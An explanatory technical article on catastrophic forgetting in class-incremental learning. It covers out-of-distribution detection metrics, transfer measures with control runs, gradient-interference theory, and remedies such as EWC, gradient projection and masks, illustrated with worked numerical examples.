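# Catastrophic forgetting and the transfer of knowledge between known and unknown samples in class-incremental learning

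## Class-incremental learning, known and unknown inputs, and how transfer is measured

Class-incremental learning trains a classifier in stages. Groups of classes arrive one after another, and most of a group's data is no longer available once training on that group ends. The classifier must then sort each input among all the classes so far, without being told which group it came from. Neural networks do this badly because training on a new group tends to erase much of what they learned about older ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A classifier in use also receives inputs from classes it has never learned, and it should reject these instead of assigning them to a class it knows. The same weights process both kinds of input, so training that changes how the network handles known inputs can also improve or worsen how it handles unknown ones.

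### The setting

Ten classes of photographs can be split into five tasks, where a task is a batch of classes that the network trains on together: cats and dogs, then cows and horses, cars and trucks, ships and aeroplanes, and finally frogs and deer. After the third task, the network has trained on six classes, and it classifies a test photograph of a cat correctly only if it picks "cat" out of all six. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses a popular test problem with the same structure, Split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

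Task-incremental learning follows the same sequence but reveals the task at test time. The model receives the cat photograph together with the label "task 1", so it only has to choose between "cat" and "dog". Van de Ven and colleagues write the task-incremental problem as a mapping $f: X \times C \to Y$, which takes an input and its task and returns a class within that task. They write the class-incremental problem as $f: X \to C \times Y$, which takes only the input and returns both the task and the class. The training data can be identical in the two settings, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) accordingly lists disjoint label sets for both.

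When the task is given at test time, an engineer can train a separate network for each task and forget nothing. When the task is hidden, the system must also choose among the five networks. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, therefore split the class-incremental problem into within-task prediction, which means choosing the right class when the task is given, and task-id prediction, which means inferring the task. A network that retained every within-task distinction perfectly but assigned every photograph to task 5 would score 100% in the task-incremental test and 20% in the class-incremental one.

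### A classifier that grows

Most of the networks in this literature have two parts. A feature extractor $h$ turns an image into a list of numbers, say 512 of them, and an output layer turns those numbers into one score per class. For class $c$ the score is

$$z_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

where $w_c$ is that class's row of 512 weights and $b_c$ is a constant. This raw score is the logit. After task 1 the output layer has two rows, and each later task adds two more until there are ten. The feature extractor keeps its size, and every task trains the same weights inside it. In their task-incremental experiments van de Ven and colleagues gave each task its own output units and ignored the rest at test time, whereas their class-incremental experiments used one shared output layer.

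The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp z_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp z_j(x)}$$

The sum runs over every class in the output layer, so adding rows for new classes immediately lowers the probabilities of the old ones if their logits stay the same. If a cat photograph has logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.88. If task 2 then adds rows that give the same photograph logits of 4 for "cow" and 0 for "horse", the probability of "cat" drops to 0.26 and the network predicts "cow", although the old logits haven't changed.

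The most common remedy for forgetting is a replay buffer, a small store of samples from earlier tasks that the trainer mixes into later training. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) write the resulting objective as the sum of the losses on current and replayed data, sometimes with a weight on one of them. A buffer of fixed size holds fewer samples per class as classes accumulate. If each task adds two classes, a buffer of 200 photographs holds 100 per class after task 1 and 20 per class after task 5.

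Storing more samples can improve accuracy. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes. Their method, GEM, uses stored samples to block weight updates that would raise the loss on old tasks. Its final accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored samples to 0.654 with 5,120, about a tenth of the training data. However, GEM was given the task identity throughout, so these figures are not class-incremental accuracies. Replay is still in use, and *Gated subspace alignment with drift compensation for parameter-efficient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) lists it as one of three main families of class-incremental methods, alongside limits on weight changes and networks that add new parts.

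### Rejecting unknown inputs

A known sample is an input from a class the model has been trained on so far, and an unknown sample is an input from any other class. Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so a network trained only on cats and dogs will divide all its probability between them even for a photograph of a truck. To reject such inputs, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection computes a familiarity score $S(x)$ for each input and accepts the input as known only if the score exceeds a threshold. University of Illinois Chicago's *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification* stresses that the classifier in this setting has trained only on known classes and must reject unknown inputs as they arrive while still classifying the rest. Ordinary outlier detection, by contrast, typically looks for unusual items within a given dataset.

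The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. The energy score uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_j \exp z_j(x)$$

with the sign under which higher means more familiar. Imagine a cat photograph with logits of 6 and 1, and a truck photograph with logits of 2 and −3. The gap between the logits is 5 in both cases, so the largest softmax probability is 0.993 for both and cannot separate them. The energy scores are about 6.0 and 2.0, and a threshold of 4 accepts the cat and rejects the truck. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, report that the energy score suffers less from overconfidence than scores based on probabilities. It still depends on the logits, which means that anything in later training that shifts the logits also shifts the score.

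AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a familiarity score separates known from unknown samples. It is the probability that a random known sample scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if four known samples score 6.0, 5.0, 4.0 and 2.5, and four unknown samples score 4.5, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the known sample scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, and AUROC is 0.81.

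FPR@95 is the share of unknown samples that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of known samples. With only four known samples, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just below 2.5. Two of the four unknown samples pass that threshold, so FPR@95 is 50%. Some papers instead report the share of unknown samples rejected at the same threshold.

Forgetting affects these measures differently. If the score of the weakest known sample, perhaps one from an old class, drops from 2.5 to 0.5, AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.69. FPR@95 rises from 50% to 100%, because a threshold low enough to keep that sample also accepts every unknown sample. A few badly remembered samples can therefore make FPR@95 very poor while AUROC still looks tolerable.

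### Two kinds of unknown

"Unknown" describes an input's relation to a model at a given moment. A future-class unknown belongs to a class that a later task will teach. A foreign unknown belongs to no task in the sequence, and experimenters usually take it from another dataset. In the running example:

| Photograph | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 | After task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
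| Cat (task 1) | known | known | known | known | known |
| Truck (task 3) | future-class unknown | future-class unknown | known | known | known |
| Frog (task 5) | future-class unknown | future-class unknown | future-class unknown | future-class unknown | known |
| House number from another dataset | foreign unknown | foreign unknown | foreign unknown | foreign unknown | foreign unknown |

Rejecting the truck is correct after task 2 but an error after task 3. After task 1 there are two known classes and eight future ones, and after task 4 there are eight known classes and two future ones. After task 5, no future classes remain to test with as unknowns. A change in AUROC between tasks 1 and 4 may therefore come from a change in the network or in the test.

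Unknown samples from an unrelated dataset avoid part of this problem, since the same pool can be used at every step. They may also be easier to detect, because a network might recognise them by their style or resolution. Those cues would not help it distinguish a truck from similar-looking cars it has already learned when the images come from the same dataset. According to Zhu and colleagues, work on OOD detection usually draws its unknown samples from an unrelated dataset, while work on "open-set recognition" holds back some classes of the same dataset.

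Once a model has learned cows in task 2, a cow is a known sample, but it is still out-of-distribution (OOD) for task 1. Kim and colleagues call detecting such samples among the learned tasks "closed-world" OOD detection, and use "open-world" only for inputs that belong to no learned class.

### Where the forgetting problem came from

From the start, researchers expected some interference between old and new learning. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested it might be mild, because the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found severe interference when they trained a small network on addition. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to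 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five passes over the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by 15 passes the network answered none of the original sums correctly. Early training on the twos disrupted even 1+2 and 2+1, which were on both lists.

People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list gradually. The contrast with the abrupt loss in neural networks led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic". Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if their data are interleaved during training, so lack of capacity does not explain the loss. A network that scores zero on an old task may still retain some of what it learned in its weights. French describes networks that failed completely on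 old items but relearned them very quickly, along with later cases in which the networks lost more of what they had learned.

A year later, Roger Ratcliff trained networks on items one after another and then tested their recognition memory. In Ratcliff (1990), *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, one of the field's founding papers, the networks again rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Ratcliff also found a problem more relevant to unknown inputs. With further learning, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or went up and down, although one would expect it to improve. He tried several changes to the networks, including a memory learned in advance and a context signal, but none solved these problems. The parallel with OOD detection is loose because Ratcliff's new items were individual patterns, not whole unseen classes.

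Both experiments used networks that are tiny by present standards, and French cites work from the 1990s in which prior training on a highly regular domain eliminated the interference. But according to van de Ven and colleagues, two groups showed in 2013 that the larger, deep networks then coming into use also forget catastrophically. Research on detecting novel inputs also continues, and the publication list of the University of Illinois Chicago group includes a 2026 conference paper by Momeni, Xiao and Liu on OOD detection during continual learning.

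### The accuracy matrix

Mean accuracy across tasks doesn't distinguish forgetting old tasks from failing to learn new ones. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second, having forgotten the first completely, has the same mean as a network that retains the first task perfectly but learns nothing of the second. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore test the model on every task after each stage of training. Their matrix entry $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. The table below uses invented numbers for the first three tasks of the running example, with one row for each group of test samples, plus two rows for unknown samples.

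| Test samples | Measure | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: cats, dogs | accuracy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Task 2: cows, horses | accuracy | 0 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Task 3: cars, trucks | accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Future-class unknowns | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.75 | none left |
| Foreign unknowns | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Average accuracy after the last of $T$ tasks is the mean of the last column's accuracies, here (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.94)/3 = 0.60. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it:

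$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

In the table, this is ((0.30 − 0.96) + (0.55 − 0.92))/2 = −0.515. A positive value would mean that performance on earlier tasks had improved after the model learned later ones.

Average forgetting is a close relative. It takes each earlier task's best accuracy at any previous stage and subtracts the final accuracy:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le i < T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

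Accuracy on both earlier tasks in the table peaks right after training, so $F$ is 0.515, which equals backward transfer with the opposite sign. The two measures differ when accuracy on an old task first rises and then falls. If accuracy on cats and dogs had risen from 0.80 to 0.86 and then fallen to 0.30, backward transfer for that task would be −0.50 and forgetting would be 0.56.

Forward transfer is meant to capture the benefit of earlier tasks for later ones. It compares accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it with $\bar b_j$, the accuracy of a randomly initialised network:

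$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - \bar b_j\right)$$

This formula suits learners that are given the task at test time. Suppose such a network scores 0.56 on cows and horses before learning them, and 0.60 on cars and trucks before learning those, while a random network scores 0.50. Forward transfer is then (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. In class-incremental learning, the output layer has no rows yet for the coming classes, so the table entries for those classes are zero however useful the features may be, and they don't measure transfer.

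The rows for unknown samples need separate treatment because AUROC and accuracy have different chance levels and should not be averaged together. The fall from 0.90 to 0.78 for foreign unknowns also combines forgetting with the effect of a larger known set, which grows from two classes to six. OOD forgetting is the loss, by the end of the sequence, in how well a task's samples can be distinguished from unknown ones. Studies of it avoid combining the two effects by tracking each task's samples separately.

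Accuracy and backward transfer can depend strongly on the training schedule. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks, each with the same ten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. On shuffled data from all the tasks, the same kind of network improved from 0.83 to 0.89 with more passes, so the extra training did harm only when the tasks came in sequence. The experiment adds no new classes, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in class-incremental learning.

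### Transfer as a difference from a control run

In the invented matrix, the score on cats and dogs fell from 0.96 to 0.30, partly because the network was trained on later tasks and partly because the test became harder. The network chose between two classes after task 1 and among six after task 3. Suppose a network trained on all six classes together scores 0.90 on cats and dogs. Then 0.06 of the drop comes from the larger number of classes, and the remaining 0.60 comes from learning the tasks in sequence.

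Transfer between known and unknown samples needs the same kind of comparison. Let $m_B$ be a measure of performance on group $B$, with higher values better. The transfer from group $A$ to group $B$ is

$$\text{Transfer}_{A \to B} = m_B(\text{run with training on } A) - m_B(\text{control run without it})$$

In known-to-unknown transfer, $A$ is a set of known classes and $m_B$ measures how well the model separates unknown samples from known ones. In unknown-to-known transfer, $A$ is a set of training samples from outside the known classes, which get no class of their own, and $m_B$ is accuracy on known classes. Transfer has the same sign as the difference, unless $m_B$ is FPR@95, for which lower is better and the sign is reversed.

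An invented example shows how a before-and-after comparison can get even the direction of transfer wrong. A network learns cats and dogs in task 1, then cows and horses in task 2. With only cats and dogs as the known samples and a fixed pool of foreign unknowns, its AUROC falls from 0.90 after task 1 to 0.86 after task 2, which looks like harm. A control run starts from the same task 1 weights and makes the same number of updates, but trains on more photographs of cats and dogs. Its AUROC falls to 0.82, perhaps because long training on two classes makes the network overconfident about everything. Compared with the control, learning cows and horses raised AUROC by 0.04.

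Measuring transfer in the other direction can be just as misleading. Suppose the trainer adds foreign photographs while the network learns cows and horses, and accuracy on those two classes rises from 0 to 0.92. If the control run without the foreign photographs reaches 0.94, their contribution was −0.02, and the entire rise came from ordinary training.

The choice of control determines what the experiment measures. If the control run skips task 2, it also skips thousands of weight updates, so the difference between the runs includes the effect of longer training. Replacing task 2 with more data from task 1 keeps the number of updates constant and isolates the effect of the new classes' content. For foreign photographs, a control that uses random noise instead tests whether their content matters or whether any additional input would have the same effect. Both runs must be tested on the same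 samples, and the known samples must come from classes that both runs have learned. Results also vary by chance, so if repeated runs with different random starting weights differ by 0.03, a transfer of 0.04 from a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced formulas for forward and backward transfer. The baseline for forward transfer is an untrained network, which is easy to beat, and backward transfer has no baseline. On the rotated digits, GEM reached a backward transfer of +0.05 with one pass over the data, which they interpreted as new tasks helping old ones. However, GEM also kept using stored samples from the old tasks throughout, and they had added a small constant that biased its updates towards such gains. The improvement could have come from the new rotations or from the continued use of old data. A run that kept the memory but left out the new tasks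 would distinguish between these explanations. In a review seven years later, van de Ven and colleagues still described positive backward transfer as hard to achieve in deep networks.

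## How training on new classes overwrites shared weights

When the network in the running example trains on cows and horses, only photographs of those animals determine the weight updates. The network's outputs for cats and dogs depend on the same weights, so each update changes those outputs too.

### Interference between gradients

Write $f(x)$ for one output of the network on input $x$. Suppose the network takes a gradient step on a new sample $x'$ with target $y'$, using half the squared error as the loss. The weights change by

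$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)\,\nabla f(x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $\nabla f(x')$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. For a small step, the output on an old sample $x$ changes by $\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta w$, which gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The old output therefore changes in proportion to the error on the new sample and to the overlap (dot product) of the two gradients. Suppose the old sample's gradient is (0.5, 0.2, 0) and the new one's is (0.4, −0.1, 0.7). Their overlap is 0.18. If the new output is 2 below its target and the learning rate is 0.1, the old output rises by 0.036. If the overlap were zero, the old output would not change, however large the error on the new sample.

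The shift can raise or lower the loss on the old sample, depending on that sample's current error. The same calculation for losses gives $\Delta L(x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x')$. The old loss rises if the two loss gradients point in opposing directions and falls if they agree, so interference and positive transfer correspond to opposite signs of this dot product. However, if the network already fits the old sample exactly, it has no error left to reduce, and any change in its output for that sample makes the fit worse. This helps explain why positive backward transfer is hard to obtain.

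Gradient overlap also predicts which samples a language model forgets. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) divided questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained the model on the second group. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, it compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third. Most of the forgetting occurred in the strongly opposed third.

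### A two-weight example

A linear model with two weights shows what happens when training continues until the new task is fully learned. The model predicts $w \cdot x$, and the true weights are (1, 1). Task A has the single input (1, 0), with correct output 1. Task B has the single input $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with correct output $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. The true weights solve both tasks, so the tasks don't contradict each other. The gradient of a linear model's output is the input, so the tasks' overlap is $\cos\theta$.

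Training on A from (0, 0) moves the weights along A's input and stops at (1, 0). These weights predict $\cos\theta$ for task B, which is too low by $\sin\theta$. Training on B then moves the weights along B's input until the shortfall is gone:

$$w = (1, 0) + \sin\theta\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = (1 + \sin\theta\cos\theta,\ \sin^2\theta)$$

The prediction for A is now $1 + \sin\theta\cos\theta$ instead of 1, and the squared error on A is

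$$\sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta = \tfrac14 \sin^2 2\theta$$

| Angle θ | Shortfall on B before learning it | Overlap | Output on A after B (correct: 1) | Squared error on A | Squared error on A after five rounds of A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.188 | 0.019 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
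| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.188 | below 0.001 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Identical inputs cause no forgetting because the model already fits B. At 90°, the model has much to learn about B, but it does so with a weight that A doesn't use. Forgetting requires both an error on B and an overlap between the two tasks' inputs, and the product of the two is largest at 45°. At that angle, training on B moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and the model forgets task A even though its weights are now closer to the true weights (1, 1), which solve both tasks.

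### Results for linear regression

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved general versions of these results. They assumed that the linear model has more weights than any one task's data can determine, that it trains to convergence on each task, and that a single weight vector fits all tasks exactly. Principal angles extend the angle θ to tasks with many inputs. When the model trains once on each of two tasks, no labelling causes forgetting if and only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°.

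If training alternates between the two tasks for $k$ stages in total, the average squared error over both tasks is at most

$$\tfrac12 \max_i\,(\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}\,(1 - \cos^2\theta_i)$$

The worst angle satisfies $\cos^2\theta = (k-1)/k$. It is 45° after one round and about 18° after five, so the last column of the table peaks at a small angle. Nearly identical tasks interfere little at first, but each repetition also corrects only a little of the error.

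Evron and colleagues also constructed long sequences in which the model sees each task once and forgets almost everything it learned earlier. When a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle or in random order, forgetting must shrink towards zero. Class-incremental learning without replay is like the first case because old classes never return. The analysis assumes that one weight vector fits every task, which is reasonable for a large network that could learn all classes together. However, it measures forgetting on the training inputs, and the measure can't be negative, so it can't show improvement on an old task.

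Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, removed both restrictions. Each task has its own true weights $w_i^*$, and forgetting is the rise in error on fresh data. In exchange, they assumed that all inputs are independent Gaussian noise. With $p$ weights, $n$ samples per task, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $r = 1 - n/p$, the expected forgetting after two tasks is

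$$\mathbb{E}[F] = -r(1-r)\,\|w_1^*\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|w_2^* - w_1^*\|^2 + \frac{n r \sigma^2}{p-n-1}$$

for $p \ge n+2$. Take 100 weights, 50 samples per task, no noise and true weight vectors of length 1. If both tasks have the same true weights, forgetting is −0.25, so the second task improves the first. It is 0.75 if the two vectors are perpendicular and 1.75 if they are opposite.

More weights reduce forgetting in this model. Increasing the number of weights from 100 to 1,000 lowers forgetting in the perpendicular case from 0.75 to 0.05. But with so few samples per weight, the error on task 1 right after learning it is still 0.95, compared with 1 for an untrained model, so there was little to forget. Goldfarb and Hand (2025) give a more useful guarantee in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*. For a two-task problem modelled on shuffled inputs, they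 prove that a model with enough excess weights still has a low error on the first task after training on the second.

With more than two tasks, similarity between tasks can increase forgetting. Lin and colleagues considered four tasks, the first two of which use different input features from the last two. By their formula, making the first two less alike reduces average forgetting when there are fewer than about 2.6 weights per sample. They found the same pattern with a convolutional network on handwritten digits, where each task was to decide whether an image belonged to a chosen set of digits. Sharing more digits between tasks reduced forgetting when there were two tasks, but sharing more between the first two of four tasks increased it. The digit results are averages over only three runs, and the tasks are yes-or-no questions with overlapping classes, unlike the disjoint classes of class-incremental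 learning.

### When the features themselves change

In a linear model, the inputs determine the gradient overlap, which stays constant during training, but in a network with a hidden layer, the overlap changes as the network's features change. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied this with a small "student" network that learns to imitate two fixed "teacher" networks, one after the other. The student uses the same hidden layer for both tasks but a separate output layer for each. They derived equations for the student's error throughout training, assuming random Gaussian inputs, a fresh sample at every step and a very large number of input dimensions.

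They solved the equations for a student with two hidden units and teachers with one each. The student had enough units to represent both teachers, but it still forgot the first, and it forgot the most when the teachers' features overlapped to an intermediate degree. They suggest that a student can dedicate separate hidden units to unrelated teachers, but that partial overlap makes this harder. Overlap sped up learning of the second task at first, but later left the student stuck at a higher error.

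In simulations with wide hidden layers, Lee and colleagues separately varied how similar the tasks' features and output weights were. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two similarities were about equal. The temporary peak in forgetting was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features but the same output weights, whereas forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical.

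Whether intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting therefore depends on how similarity is defined. It does when similarity means the angle between inputs, as in the two-weight example, or feature overlap, as in the student network. In the two-task formula of Lin and colleagues, where similarity is the distance between true weights, forgetting grows with distance.

### Where in the network the damage sits

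Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that forgetting in image classifiers comes mainly from changes in the layers near the output. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes and trained three types of network on one task and then the other, with a separate output layer for each. During training on task 2, the networks' internal representations of task 1 images barely changed in layers near the input but changed a great deal near the output. Freezing the layers nearest the input had little effect on how well the networks learned task 2. Resetting layers near the output to their values from the end of task 1 recovered much more of the lost accuracy than resetting the same number near the input. Changes were also concentrated near the output in a second test, where all tasks shared one output layer and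 only the kinds of animals and objects within each class changed between tasks.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that similarity between tasks had seemingly contradictory effects on forgetting. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less after a second object task than after an animal task. But when a network had first learned two animals and two objects together, a later object task hurt the object classes more than the animal classes. They attribute the difference to what each network had learned to separate. The first was never trained to tell animals from objects, so its features for the two overlapped. The second was, so the updates for objects interfered less with its animal classes.

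They tested this explanation by adding an "other" class, with images from classes outside both tasks, while the network learned its first two classes. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and reduced later forgetting. They then blended the second task's images with the first task's in varying proportions, and forgetting was greatest for an intermediate blend.

A layer can change a lot without losing information about old classes. If training only reordered the features, for example, the old output layer would fail even though the features still held the same information. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) uses linear probes to test how much of this information remains. A probe is a new linear classifier trained on the network's frozen features with the old task's data,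 so its accuracy shows how well a new output layer could classify the old classes.

On the same two-task split of CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy on task 1 fell from about 85% to 64% after task 2, while the accuracy of a probe on its last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In the two blocks nearest the input, probe accuracy rose by about one point. The gap was wider over ten tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the first task dropped from 82.2% to 20.8% but a probe at the end still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, 21.2%, but the probe reached 70.5%. This may be why Ramasesh and colleagues, who measured ordinary accuracy, found that width made almost no difference to forgetting.

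These figures overstate what survives in a class-incremental learner. The probe trains on the old task's full data, which the learner no longer has. Even the first block's features gave a probe accuracy of 63.5% on the two-task split, so part of the final score reflects generic features that any image task would teach. The experiments also told the model which task each test image belonged to. A probe that still distinguishes cats from dogs doesn't show that the features distinguish cats from cows, and Davari and colleagues leave class-incremental learning to future work.

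### Remedies that act on the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change weights that mattered for old tasks. While the network learns task B, the method minimises

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

where $w_{A,i}$ is weight $i$ after task A and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is an average over old data of the squared gradient with respect to that weight.

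In the two-weight example, A's gradient is (1, 0), so only the first weight counts as important. A strong penalty holds that weight at 1 while training on B raises the second weight to 1, and the model solves both tasks. If all the inputs and the true weights are rotated by 45°, the angles between them stay the same, so plain training forgets as much as before. But A's gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and both weights have an importance of 0.5. The penalty then restricts movement equally in all directions, including the one that is harmless to A, so it can only shorten the step. Stopping halfway cuts the squared error on A to a quarter of what plain training causes, but leaves B with a quarter of its initial squared error.

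Davari and colleagues measured this tradeoff by training a network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then on indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. The stronger of two EWC settings preserved ImageNet accuracy better than any other method they compared. However, its accuracy on scenes was 42.1%, compared with 56.9% for plain training, and its accuracy on birds was 38.3%, compared with 54.5%.

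When all tasks share one output layer, the penalty may barely help. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) compared methods on Split MNIST, the five two-digit tasks, without telling the network which task each image came from. Final accuracy was 19.7% with no protection, 19.8% with EWC and 22.2% with a related weight penalty. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, reached 80.3%. The same method reached only 29.0% on the harder CIFAR-10, so penalising output changes does not work well on every dataset.

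Hidekel and Raviv trace the failure to the mismatch in the rotated example: importance assigned weight by weight need not line up with the changes that damage old outputs. They also derived a formula that predicts the shift in old outputs before training on the new task begins:

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B$$

Here $K_{AB}$ holds the gradient overlaps between old and new samples, $K_{BB}$ holds those among new samples, $r_B$ is the current error on the new task, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a uniform penalty on weight changes. In the two-weight example, $K_{AB} = \cos\theta$, $K_{BB} = 1$, $r_B = -\sin\theta$ and $\lambda = 0$, so the formula gives the shift of $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ found above. The formula is exact for squared error when only a linear output layer trains on fixed features. It is an approximation when the features also change, and the theory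 does not yet cover the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.

Gradient projection removes the harmful part of each update directly. If $g$ is the new gradient and $g_A$ an old one, the simplest version replaces $g$ by

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_A}{g_A \cdot g_A}\,g_A$$

The result has no overlap with $g_A$. In the example, only the second weight can move, and training reaches (1, 1) however the axes are oriented. Learning is slower when tasks are similar. If the two gradients are 10° apart, removing the overlap leaves only 17% of the gradient's length, and a small step reduces the loss on B only 3% as much as an unrestricted step would. Each protected direction also leaves fewer directions for learning later tasks. In a deep network, the old gradients change as the weights move, so stored ones become outdated.

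Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's GEM instead recomputes gradients for old tasks from stored samples and changes the update only when they conflict with the new gradient. This allows updates that help old tasks, but requires a buffer and extra computation at every step. A projection method without a buffer failed on the shared output layer in Hidekel and Raviv's experiments, as EWC did.

Masks avoid interference by giving each task its own subset of weights. In the example, task A could use only the first weight and task B only the second. At 45°, B's weight would become 2 and both predictions would be correct. But the model must know which mask to apply, because with B's mask the prediction for A's input is 0. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) note that some of these methods need the task's identity at test time, which they call an unrealistic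 assumption. They also note that networks can grow quickly if they add parts for each task. Class-incremental versions have to infer the mask, some with an OOD detector for each task.

### Forgetting in pretrained and large models

Pretraining on broad data gives a network useful features before the first task, but it doesn't prevent interference. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3 on a sequence of tasks. Training on medical exam questions lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 32.5 percentage points. Selecting the training samples by their gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points.

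The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

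They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's output probabilities $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model's $\pi$, averaged over inputs from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a model is trained to label images of even digits, and any even digit counts as a correct label. For one image, it starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "2", 0.1 for "4" and 0.5 for "3". Training could change these to 0.784, 0.196 and 0.02, which keeps the ratio between the two correct answers, or to 0.196, 0.784 and 0.02, which reverses it. Either way, the model answers correctly 98% of the time, but the divergence between the starting and final probabilities is 1.27 in the first case and 1.69 in the second.

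Shenfeld and colleagues ran this kind of task with a small network that had also learned to classify clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations 52% to 55%. In the language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The oracle test on the small network, in which they chose the supervised labels to minimise the divergence, is more persuasive than the correlation. Supervised training with those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

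The interference formula may explain this result. The shift in old outputs depends on the gradient overlap and on how far the new outputs must move. Runs that share the same old and new tasks may have similar overlaps, so they would differ mainly in how far the new outputs move. The divergence could be a poor predictor of forgetting across different pairs of tasks. In the two-weight example, the output on B moves furthest at 90°, where nothing is forgotten. Class-incremental learning also leaves less freedom to choose a nearby solution, because a photograph of a cow has one correct label and the original model gives that label no probability. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they lack a mechanism and have not tested the largest models.

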